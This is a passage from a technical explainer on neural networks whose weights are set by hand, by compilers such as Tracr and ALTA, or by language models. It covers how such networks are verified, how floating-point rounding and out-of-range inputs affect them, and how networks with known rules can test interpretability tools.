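If a network's outputs are fed back in as inputs, the bound must also hold after every step. Anand and colleagues prove this for their Q-learning network by induction. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.9, the bound on the table entries is 10. If every entry is at most 10 before an update, the reward plus 0.9 times the best next entry is at most 1 + 9 = 10. The new entry is a weighted average of that sum and the old entry, so it is also at most 10, however long the network runs.

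### Checking every case

If y is also a whole number, the fan controller has 2 × 101 × 101 = 20,402 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. If the demand y can be fractional, it is enough to check y = 0 and y = 100 for each allowed a and x. With a and x fixed, the flag e is 0 or 1 and neither p nor q has a bend between those two values of y, so the output is a straight line in y. If it is right at both ends, it is right everywhere in between, so 2 × 101 × 2 = 404 cases cover every real y in the range.

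Random testing is weaker because it can miss rare errors. If the designer had used C = 99 in the first gate, the network would be wrong only when y is 100 and the gate is closed, where it would output 21 instead of 20. That is 132 of the 20,402 cases, and a test on 100 random inputs would miss all of them about half the time. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured this on networks that a language model had written. They changed single weights, and 567 of the changes made a network wrong on at least one input. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of those changes.

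They proved that 12 of 15 written networks are exact on every input in a stated range, and each proof took about a minute or less. Some of these ranges are far too large to check case by case. For example, one network uses the Luhn algorithm to check 16-digit card numbers, and there are 10¹⁶ of those. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a sum, and the number is valid if the sum ends in 0. The sum can only be a whole number from 0 to 144, so they covered every card number by following those 145 values through the network, which took a tenth of a second.

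Another network finds shortest paths on a map, and the number of possible maps is unlimited. For each place, the network stores 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far, or 0 if that would be negative. In each round, it compares each place's value with each neighbour's value minus the length of the connecting road, and keeps the largest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this update on all 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur. Induction over the rounds extends the result to maps of any size, provided there are enough rounds.

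The proof also shows that the network is exact only for distances up to 4,096. It outputs 4,096 for anything farther away. Earlier tests found no errors because they used maps of up to 200 places with roads of length 5 at most, where no distance can exceed 995.

Any such check compares the network with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. A network that computes the day of the week had a constant of 4 where it needed 5, so every answer was off by one day. Checking one date against a calendar would reveal the mistake, but a reference program with the same mistake would agree with the network on every date. Similarly, if whoever wrote the fan rule meant "30 or above", all 404 cases would pass, but the fan would still be wrong at 30 degrees.

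When the inputs are continuous and the network runs for many steps, a proof by cases may not be practical. Anand and colleagues proved their construction on paper and then ran the network alongside ordinary Q-learning on 252 random decision problems of 500 steps each. The two agreed on the best action at every step. Their table entries differed slightly because the network computes a maximum only approximately. The largest error fell from 0.00019 to 0.0000011 as the researchers made that approximation sharper.

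### Inputs outside the range

The fan controller is exact for the inputs it was designed for, but it has no way to signal that an input is outside that range. Suppose someone replaces the thermometer with one that reports fractions of a degree. With the alarm on and a demand of 70, the outputs near the threshold are:

| x | e | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
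| 30.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 31 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

At 30.25 degrees the fan stops, although the rule permits only speeds of 20 and 70 here. The ramp is partway up, so e is 0.25, which is too little to open the gate for y but enough to close the gate for 20. At 30.5 degrees the speed is a partly blocked 70 that happens to equal the default of 20, so it looks normal.

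If the new thermometer reports quarter degrees, a narrower ramp makes the network exact again. The bias of r₂ becomes −30.25, and the weights from r₁ and r₂ to e become 4 and −4. For a thermometer with no fixed step, some error is unavoidable, because a ReLU network cannot jump. But the designer can make the error milder by using a single gate on the difference between y and 20:

output = 20 + ReLU(y + 80e − 100) − ReLU(80e − y − 60)

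This uses the same number of units and gives the same outputs for whole degrees. At 30.25 degrees it outputs 20, and for any temperature between 30 and 31 its output is between 20 and y.

The other failure occurs when the demand exceeds the bound of 100. If the demand is 130 and the alarm is off, p is ReLU(130 − 100) = 30 and the output is 50 instead of 20. With the alarm on and the room hot, the output is 130, as the rule requires, so testing large demands only with the gate open would miss the error. An extra unit in layer 1 fixes this by computing ReLU(y − 100), which layer 2 subtracts from its copy of y, so a demand of 130 becomes 130 − 30 = 100. However, this caps every demand at 100, even when the alarm is on.

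The same leak occurs in a network for US income tax that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. The network selects between single and joint filing with a gate whose bound is $3 million (30 in units of $100,000). The researchers predicted that errors would start at $3,029,200 for single filers and $3,014,600 for joint filers, and tests confirmed both figures. Each is $3 million plus the standard deduction for the *other* filing status, which fits a leak from the branch that should be closed. They had certified the network only up to $2 million, and they recommend that networks come with a stated range and a simple check that rejects inputs outside it.

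### Rounding and large weights

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers often run networks in float32, a number format with 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only some of the larger ones. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in float32 because rounding removes the 1 in the first addition. In the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1. Different hardware and software may add up a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same unit could give different results.

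Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a simple test for when rounding can be ruled out. Suppose all weights, biases and inputs are whole numbers. For each unit, add up the sizes of all the terms in its sum, including the bias and ignoring minus signs. If this total never exceeds 2²⁴, every intermediate result is a whole number that float32 can represent, whatever the order of the additions. Running every case on the computer is then a proof about the network as it actually runs, at least if the hardware doesn't switch to a less precise format. (The same works for quarters or eighths, with everything counted in those units.)

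In the fan controller, p has the largest total, at most 300, with up to 100 each from y, e and the bias. This is small enough that whole-number inputs cause no rounding. A demand of 0.1 can be rounded slightly, to an output of about 0.0999985, if the computer adds 100 before subtracting it.

This is harmless, but it gets worse as C grows. A designer who wants to allow for any demand might choose C = 1,000,000,000. The network would still be correct in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers around a billion are 64 apart. With the gate open, adding C to a demand of 70 gives 1,000,000,064, so the demand comes out as 64, and a demand of 20 comes out as 0. By the test above, when the demands are whole numbers up to 100, every whole number from 100 to 8,388,558 is a safe choice for C.

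The gate in the tax network has a mild form of this problem. In exact arithmetic, the network's output is within about 2 cents of the correct tax. In float32, the guaranteed error bound, which has to cover every order of addition, is $1.90. Most of the difference comes from adding 30 and subtracting it again.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did something similar on purpose to a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This hardly affects the result in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, meaning that no change to the image within a set limit should change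 the answer. For 24 of those images, Murray found a change within the limit that did change the answer. He found no such cases in the original network.

So a correct proof about the weights may not hold for the running program. Jia and Rinard (2020) made this point earlier in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, where they searched for inputs that contradict a verifier's results. Szász and colleagues go further and build networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the additions, which no analysis of the weights in exact arithmetic would detect. Small whole-number weights are the best protection, and compiled networks can usually use them.

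Anand and colleagues also added random noise after every step of the calculation to test the effect of small errors in the network's internal values. In the Q-learning network, noise of 0.00001 led to errors of about 0.0036 in the table, and ten times as much noise led to errors ten times as large. Very sharp selection steps amplified the noise. Changes to the weights can do more damage. Lehmann found that a single ordinary training update removed most of a written network's success at its games.

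### A network that sorts 16,384 numbers

The procedure also works for much larger networks. Huybrechs used it to build one that sorts a list exactly, with no training. Its basic part is a comparator, which puts two numbers x and y in order using his formulas for the maximum and minimum. The comparator has four units: ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Subtracting the fourth unit from the third gives y. Adding the first unit to y gives the larger number, and subtracting the second unit from y gives the smaller.

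Most sorting programs decide what to compare next from the results so far, which would require a great many conditionals. Huybrechs chose bitonic sort, a method from the 1960s designed for hardware, because it always compares the same positions in the same order. For four numbers it takes three rounds of two comparisons. Starting from 7, 2, 5, 9:

| Round | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st and 2nd upwards, 3rd and 4th downwards | 2, 7, 9, 5 |
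| 2 | 1st and 3rd upwards, 2nd and 4th upwards | 2, 5, 9, 7 |
| 3 | 1st and 2nd upwards, 3rd and 4th upwards | 2, 5, 7, 9 |

Each round is one layer. A list of N = 2ᴸ numbers needs L(L + 1)/2 rounds of N/2 comparators, so each layer needs 2N units.

| Numbers to sort | Hidden layers | Parameters | Non-zero | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 10 thousand | 1,400 | 0.0002 s |
| 1,024 | 55 | 230 million | 504,000 | 1.3 s |
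| 16,384 | 105 | 112 billion | 15.4 million | 467 s |

The largest network has 107 layers, including its input and output layers. Almost all of its 112 billion parameters are zero, because a full weight matrix has an entry for every pair of units in neighbouring layers, while each comparator uses only the two numbers it compares. Each of those numbers is a combination of three units in the layer before. The comparator's first two units use both numbers and the other two use one each, so a comparator has 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18 non-zero weights. A layer of 8,192 comparators therefore has about 147,000 non-zero weights out of more than a billion.

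Huybrechs stored only the non-zero weights, so a ten-year-old desktop computer with 16 GB of memory was enough to build the network. The network takes 30 milliseconds to sort a list, much longer than an ordinary sorting program.

This network can be verified without testing it on every list, which would be impossible. Bitonic sort has been proved correct, and the comparator is exact for all real numbers, so the only thing left to check is that the comparators are connected correctly. For small versions, the 0–1 principle makes this practical: if a fixed arrangement of comparators correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list. For 16 numbers, that means 65,536 tests.

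The comparator needs no bound C, but float32 still limits the size of its inputs. If the inputs are whole numbers between −K and K, the terms in a unit's sum add up to at most 6K. By the 2²⁴ test, the network is exact for K up to about 2.8 million. The limit is the same for 105 layers as for 10, because each layer only rearranges the numbers it receives.

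## Compiling whole programs: compilers and language models that write weights

The fan controller took three layers and a page of algebra. Longer programs need far more weights, and one wrong weight can ruin the result. A compiler sets the weights automatically, but it accepts only programs written in its own language. Language models can now write weights from ordinary source code or a description in English, but the weights may be wrong.

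### Attention and the residual stream

Compilers for whole programs usually produce transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or single characters, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it, so that output stays available to all later layers. A compiled transformer therefore doesn't need units that only copy values forward, like the three in the fan controller.

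The layers alternate between two kinds. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network of ReLU units that runs separately at each position, so it can compute conditions and gates only from values at that position. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes a score for every pair of positions, which determines how much the first reads from the second. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values at all positions.

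This average works like a selection when the scores are large, much as the steep ramp relies on large numbers. Suppose a head gives a score of 10 to two of four positions and 0 to the others. Those two get weights of 0.49998 each, and the others get 0.00002 each. With a score of 100 instead of 10, the unwanted weights shrink to about 10⁻⁴⁴, and the output is practically the plain average of the two selected values.

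### From a RASP program to weights

RASP's operations match these layers. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. "Select" marks all pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, and "aggregate" averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, these two operations function like an attention head.

The main example in *Tracr* is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

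```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Here "indices" holds the position numbers, so the second line lets each position read from itself and everything before it. For the input "xacx":

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions read | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
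| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 |

Tracr compiles this in six steps. It first turns the program into a graph, in which edges run from "tokens" to "is_x", and from "is_x" and "indices" to "frac_prevs". It then works out which values each variable can take, using the vocabulary and maximum length that the user fixed beforehand. With at most three tokens, "frac_prevs" can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr needs these lists of values because it stores many variables as categories, with one flag for each possible value.

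In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which are lookup tables for categories and straight-line approximations for numbers, much like the ReLU constructions for single rules. A "select" and its "aggregate" together become an attention head. The select condition sets the weights that produce the attention scores, and the averaged variable sets what the head reads and where it writes the result.

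The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. The program needs an MLP layer for "is_x" and then an attention layer for "frac_prevs". But Tracr's transformers always start with attention and end with an MLP, so the finished model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

The fifth step assigns each variable dimensions of the residual stream that no other variable uses. This model has 14 dimensions in total. Twelve hold the input, with a flag for each possible token, a flag for each position, and a constant 1 that supplies the biases. The other two hold "is_x" and "frac_prevs". The last step turns this labelled layout into ordinary weight matrices.

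One of the token flags marks an artificial token at the start of every sequence. RASP allows a selection to be empty, but softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must read from at least one token. If the selection is empty, it reads from this artificial token.

Tracr can also compile a sorting program. In a list without duplicates, a number's place in the sorted order is the count of smaller numbers. For 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. One attention layer and one MLP layer compute the counts, and a second attention layer moves each number to its place. Huybrechs' sorting network needed 105 hidden layers for 16,384 numbers because each comparator takes only two numbers, while an attention head compares all pairs at once. But the Tracr network has to be wide, since it needs a flag for every possible number and every position.

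Duplicates break this program. In 5, 5, 2, both fives have a count of 1, so they are assigned the same place and the last place stays empty. The fix is to count numbers that are smaller, or equal and earlier in the list. RASP can express this, but Tracr can't compile it because it doesn't support "and" or "or" between selections. The workaround is to add to each number a small multiple of its position, so that no two are equal.

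Tracr's attention conditions also work only on categories, not on continuous numbers. Its compiled models leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in nearly all modern language models. Because the compiler unrolls the whole program into a graph before setting any weights, a loop can run only a fixed number of times, and each pass adds new layers.

### Loops and branches

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues removed the last of these limits in *ALTA* (2025), a language and compiler modelled on RASP and Tracr. An ALTA program is a loop. In each pass, every position reads some variables from other positions through attention and updates its own variables using if-then rules. The compiler writes these steps into one layer, which the transformer applies repeatedly.

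For example, such a program can work out whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Each position stores a parity, which starts as its own digit, and a "done" flag, which starts on only at the first position. On each pass, if a position isn't done but its left neighbour is, the program replaces that position's parity with the XOR of the two parities and turns its flag on. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pass sets the second parity to 1, the next sets the third to 0, and the last sets the fourth to 1, which is correct because the string contains three ones. A longer string needs more passes but no new weights, whereas the same method compiled with Tracr would need more layers.

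Giannou, Rajput and colleagues extended the idea in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). Their input sequence contains a list of instructions, a memory and a counter that points to the current instruction. One pass through a 13-layer transformer fetches that instruction, reads the numbers it needs from memory, computes the result and stores it. The counter then moves to the next instruction or jumps to another, depending on the sign of a number in memory. The output becomes the input for the next pass.

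The same weights can run any program in this instruction set, because the program is part of the input. Someone who understood every weight would know how the machine carries out instructions, but not which rule it is following.

### Language models as writers

The written networks that Takehi and colleagues at MIT presented on 2 November 2026 came from GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers called the method weight-space programming. In one experiment, Astra had to give every weight of a game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. The games came from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method, for 500 million steps. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, began a replication the next day.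 These are the average scores:

| Game | Original written network | Replication | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

The trained network in the Breakout result was probably a poor one, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a tuned version of PPO scored about 679, although that study may have scored the game differently.

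To test whether Astra was recalling a network it had seen before, they also asked it for networks to play two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while Astra's network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0, so Astra must have worked from the rules it was given.

Astra devised a strategy and then translated it into weights. The first layer of the original Breakout network works out where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 6 of the first layer's 32 units do anything. This kind of plan suits ReLU units. Suppose the columns run from 0 to 9, and a ball in column 7 moves one column to the right in each of the five rows it still has to fall. Without a wall, it would land in column 12. If it turns back at column 9, it lands in column 6, which is 12 − 2 ReLU(12 − 9). The bounce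 is a conditional, but its two branches give the same value at column 9, so it needs no flag.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepted the scores but disputed that they show a model understands weights that come from training. He granted that turning a hand-designed algorithm into weights is a real ability. He also noted that the original study never tried the obvious alternative of writing the same strategy as ordinary code.

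Goworek and colleagues also had the models write Python programs, which scored higher than the networks whose weights the models wrote. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs. The gap was much wider for earlier models. Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Models could come up with good strategies about one model generation before they could put them into weights.

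Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a small board, this time with Python available. Without ever running the network, Astra produced one that won 54 to 55% of its games against two small trained networks. When Astra could run the network 50 times while writing it, the network won 81 to 84%. Against a trained network of the same size, Astra's networks won 26 to 43% of games without test runs and 70 to 79% with them. Maier cautions that each figure comes from a single written network.

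Writing weights can also mean editing a small fraction of them in a trained network. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra traced this to one direction in the residual stream and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. As Maier says, the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests several language models on such tasks, found that they could write working controllers from scratch but lacked the precision to patch or compress existing networks safely. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a written network that steers a real tractor.

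### Writing, testing and rewriting

Mehta and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, had language models write code that set all the weights of a small transformer, and let them revise the weights 30 to 50 times. After each attempt, the language model saw the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples. It could change the architecture, but the rules forbade any training or fitting, and a separate model audited the results for violations.

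On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance, every network written by Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The networks were usually accurate within the first few attempts, and the model spent the rest of its time making them smaller. Its smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. Two weaker models from the same family were about as accurate, but their smallest perfect networks had medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

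One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B by repeatedly replacing them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, which keeps the divisor the same. It needs only three ReLU units. One way to do this is:

u = ReLU(A − B), v = ReLU(B − A), w = ReLU(B)

new A = u + v, new B = w − v

Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), after which nothing changes and the answer is 6. The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which is exactly enough for numbers of up to three digits, because the slowest case, 999 and 1, takes 1,000 steps. Given 2,000 and 1, it would stop at (1,000, 1), well before reaching the answer. Testing only on numbers of up to three digits would not reveal this failure.

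Mehta and colleagues also measured how easy the networks are to explain. A language model described each one in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the model rebuilt it from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks again reached 100% accuracy, but the model can already sort and multiply without a description. Size is better evidence that the descriptions conveyed how the originals worked. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks written without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

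### Tasks without a known algorithm

Most tasks that people train networks for can't be written as a short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. On average, its networks classified 49.6% of the test images correctly. Classifying each image by comparing it with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7%. Astra's first layer detected features such as strokes and loops, and its second compared them with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognised zeros and ones fairly well, but only about a fifth of the nines.

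Guessing would get 10%, so Astra can put some vague knowledge into weights. Its networks for digits turned by 90 degrees did equally well, so it can also adapt that knowledge. But half a page of rules about strokes can't match learning from 60,000 examples. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) ran a similar test in which Claude Fable 5.2 could see its errors after each attempt. The model still relied on hand-crafted filters and templates like those researchers used before deep learning.

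Mehta and colleagues' best network for judging whether a film review is positive checks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns, reverses positive evidence after a word like "not", and adds up the evidence. Their networks did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but worse on the fourth, recognising paraphrases.

The largest set of tests so far, in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), shows the same divide. Astra could write analysis programs and run networks up to 50 times, but could not fit anything. It solved all 85 construction problems in which the specification alone determined the right answer. One type was to compile a program over on-off signals into a recurrent ReLU network that must follow it for 100,000 steps. Astra solved 19 of the 41 construction problems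 in which the grade depended on real data it couldn't see. When asked to repair damaged networks, it succeeded on all 59 problems determined by the specification and on 25 of the 79 that depended on unseen data.

### Twenty games nobody had seen

Breakout, Go and sorting appear in language models' training data, and good strategies for them may appear there too. Lehmann avoided this problem by using 20 unpublished puzzle games. Each shows a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and has 6 to 12 levels. The language model received each game's source code with about half of the levels removed, and had to produce a player for the missing levels. The player also had to handle new starting positions and new renderings, which could rotate the board, redraw the objects and swap the colours.

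Nine language models took part. They wrote players in several formats, and could revise them up to three times after seeing how they did on the known levels:

- weights for a fixed recurrent network with 57,289 parameters
- a network of the model's own design, with all its weights
- a Python program under similar limits on loops and computation
- a Python program with almost no limits

The four strongest models completed these percentages of episodes on the missing levels:

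| Writer | Fixed network | Own network | Limited program | Free program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43 | 84 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 68 | 87 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33 | 74 | 87 | 98 |

The written networks play the games rather than replay stored actions. Repeating a solution from the most similar known level completes only 2.5% of episodes, and repeating the best fixed pattern of actions completes 3.9%. The written networks almost always fail when given a frozen picture instead of the live one, so they must be reacting to what is on the screen.

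But every model did better writing programs than writing weights, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the game. In the fixed network, written weights completed 89% of episodes in easy games, 27% in hard games and none in the only very hard game. Free programs completed 96 to 99% at every difficulty level. A model also seems to need to understand a game before it can write weights for it. In first attempts, a model's network reached 50% only in games where its program did too.

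Much of the fixed network's weakness came from its wiring. When the language models writing the weights could rearrange the same operations freely, their success rate rose by 29 percentage points. Adding new operations, such as multiplying two values, raised it by another 6 points.

Lehmann also trained the fixed network to imitate perfect solutions to the known levels. It completed 95% of episodes on those levels but only 11% on the missing ones. Changing only the rendering of levels it had already learned cut its success from 92% to 13%, while Astra's written weights lost 1 percentage point. The network was large enough for the task, since it reached 90% when its training included the missing levels.

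The comparison between writing weights and learning them is unfair because the language models could read in the source code that colours and orientation don't matter, while the training data covered only 15 to 30 level starts per game. The result shows how much more information the source code contains than a few examples do.

### What the written networks look like

In the networks they designed themselves, the four strongest writers set 93% of the parameters to exactly zero and 90% of the rest to small whole numbers or powers of two. These networks compute NOT as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and AND as a product of two flags. Most contain loops with a fixed number of passes. Lehmann judged them to be programs in network form because of these features.

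The writers' explanations of their networks were mostly accurate. Lehmann took five good networks and predicted what would happen when parts that the writer had named were switched off, and 14 of the 17 predictions were right. In a maze game, for example, the writer had described certain values as a flood fill, which spreads outwards from a starting square to find what it can reach. Setting those values to zero cut success from 97% to 0%.

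The architectures of these networks did poorly under ordinary training. Lehmann kept the structure of 20 networks by Astra, replaced the weights with random ones and trained them. The retrained networks completed 1% of episodes, compared with 89% with Astra's weights. The function min(ReLU(x), 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so no gradient passes through it there. In 9 of the 20 networks, at least 99% of the weights had no gradient at the start of training. The other 11 networks also failed, so missing gradients at the start can't be the whole explanation. Longer training or a better method might have succeeded.

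### Noise, rounding and further training

Lehmann tested how precisely the weights have to be right by adding random noise, measured relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. The table gives the success rates for 18 networks of each kind:

| Noise | None | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, all weights | 51% | 31% | 5% |
| Fixed network, non-zero weights only | 51% | 45% | 8% |
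| Own network, all weights | 95% | 72% | 44% |

At the lowest noise level, most of the damage to the fixed network comes from noise added to weights that should be zero. If the typical weight in a matrix is 10,000, noise of 0.00001% is only about 0.001. But wherever a zero was meant to keep two values separate, that noise lets one slightly affect the other, and there are thousands of zeros. The fixed network also contains a loop that runs 128 times, so these errors can grow.

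Lower precision causes similar problems. Graphics processors often use TF32, a format that rounds the numbers going into a multiplication to 11 binary digits. TF32 represents every whole number exactly only up to 2,048, compared with about 16.8 million for float32. Of 60 written networks, 11 made different moves in TF32. The fan controller's largest weight is 100, so TF32 would still represent its weights exactly.

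One reason to write a rule as a network is that training might then improve it. Lehmann trained 18 written networks further with PPO, and their average success fell from 50% to 1%. Most of the drop came with the first updates, and random weight changes of the same size did as much damage. Methods that changed the weights less did less damage, but no variant for any game beat both the written network it started from and training from scratch.

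He then asked the models for weights that could withstand noise. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, with a small loss of success. PPO still ruined them, because its first update was now 10 to 100 times larger relative to the weights. This is probably because robust networks lack very large weights, so a step of the same absolute size is a larger relative change.

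Lehmann's training results come from only six games, and on two of them the written networks hardly worked before training. He tried rewarding players for getting closer to a solution as well as for finishing a level, but success was still all or nothing, which he says makes these games a poor test of combining writing weights with reinforcement learning. Compiled networks can benefit from training under other conditions, as KBANN's did with smooth units, weights of 4 and labelled examples instead of rewards.

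### How far "programs in network form" applies

Lehmann's description fits the other written networks too. He rebuilt 21 of the language networks by Mehta and colleagues and found that 99% of their parameters were zero and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. He attributes this to a language model first finding a symbolic solution and then expressing it in weights.

The rules of the experiments encourage this, however. Lehmann's writers had no tools, and both studies forbade fitting and searching for weights. A writer therefore had to choose weights whose effects it could work out in advance, which favours zeros and small whole numbers. A language model that could adjust its weights against data might produce something quite different, although the result would then be partly due to the fitting.

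The choice of games also helps explain why programs do best, since the source code specifies exactly how to recognise each object and a short program can solve the games. Lehmann suggests trying natural images, for which no exact rule exists. The digit networks are a step in that direction. They too consist of hand-designed detectors and templates, which supports his description of what language models write, but their poor results mean that success in the games is weak evidence of success on tasks without exact rules.

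Lehmann's comparison with limited programs is less even than it looks in the table. On average, the programs completed 91% of episodes and the networks 79%, but the programs could use more operations, such as division and comparison, and language models have far more practice with Python. He designed the free-architecture test after seeing the fixed network's results, and treats it as exploratory. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models he was testing, designed the test software and the analysis.

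When a program would do, it is still more practical than writing weights. The written networks were less successful than the programs and slower, taking about 36 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for an ordinary Python player.

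## Testing interpretability tools on networks whose rules are known

When an interpretability tool returns a circuit for a trained network, researchers have no known correct answer to compare it with. They usually test the circuit's effect instead, by ablating everything outside it (replacing those values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs) and checking whether the behaviour persists. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the result depends on which replacement they use, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

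One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences like "Tom and Anna went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the values in one part of the model at a time with values from other inputs. This changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average for parts inside the published circuit, and 0.9% for parts outside it. But some parts outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it, so the published circuit is a poor standard for testing interpretability tools.

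Researchers know the rules a compiled network follows before they run an interpretability tool on it, so they can check the tool's output against those rules. *Tracr* compares developing tools without such networks to inventing a microscope lens and never pointing it at a familiar shape.

### An interchange intervention by hand

The rule of the fan controller is "if the alarm is on and the temperature is above 30, pass the demand y, otherwise output 20". Its units r₁ and r₂ together should represent "hot". To test this, take a base input with the alarm on, 20 degrees and a demand of 70, and a source input with the alarm off and 34 degrees. Then run the network on the base input, but with some values copied from the source:

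| Run | r₁ | r₂ | a | e | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Source | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Base, with r₁ and r₂ copied | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Base, with only r₁ copied | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 370 | 0 | 370 |
| Base, with only e copied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Copying both temperature units should make the network behave as if the room were hot, the alarm on and the demand 70. The rule and the network both give 70 in that case. Neither input gives 70 by itself, so the swap must have combined the heat from one with the alarm and demand from the other.

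Copying r₁ alone gives a fan speed of 370, which no permitted input can produce. The flag for "hot" is the difference r₁ − r₂, so neither unit represents it alone. A tool that tests one unit at a time would show that r₁ matters, but not what it represents.

In this network, e represents "alarm on and hot". The last row tests the wrong explanation that e represents "hot", which is plausible because e is 1 only in hot rooms. If that were right, copying e from the source, where the room is hot, would change the output to 70. The output stays at 20 because the source's alarm is off. If the alarm had been on, the output would have been 70 and the wrong explanation would have passed. So the choice of inputs matters as much as the number of swaps. Whether a complete set of swaps would identify a unique algorithm is a separate question.

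### What a probe finds

A linear probe for "hot" on the first layer of the fan controller is right every time, because r₁ − r₂ is 0 or 1. The second layer contains only e and y. Suppose half the inputs are hot, and the alarm is on for half of the hot inputs and half of the others. When e is 1, the room is certainly hot. When e is 0, the best guess is "not hot", which is right two times out of three. A probe on the second layer is therefore right 75% of the time. The layer represents e and y exactly, but someone who didn't know the rule might conclude from the probe's accuracy that it represents heat weakly.

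A probe can succeed on a value that the network never uses, as with the route number in the bus network. Above 30 degrees, r₁ is x − 30, so a probe on r₁ can detect with perfect accuracy whether the room is above 60 degrees. But the next layer uses only r₁ − r₂, which is 1 at both 45 and 80 degrees, so copying both units' values from an 80-degree input into a 45-degree run does not change the output.

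A more powerful probe can compute something that the network itself doesn't. For example, the fan controller never computes whether exactly one of "alarm on" and "hot" is true. This is an XOR, so a linear probe on the first layer can't compute it. A probe with two ReLU units of its own will be right every time, but only because the probe computes the XOR itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. It also cites a finding that a flexible enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to a chosen rule.

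### Circuit discovery and programs to test it on

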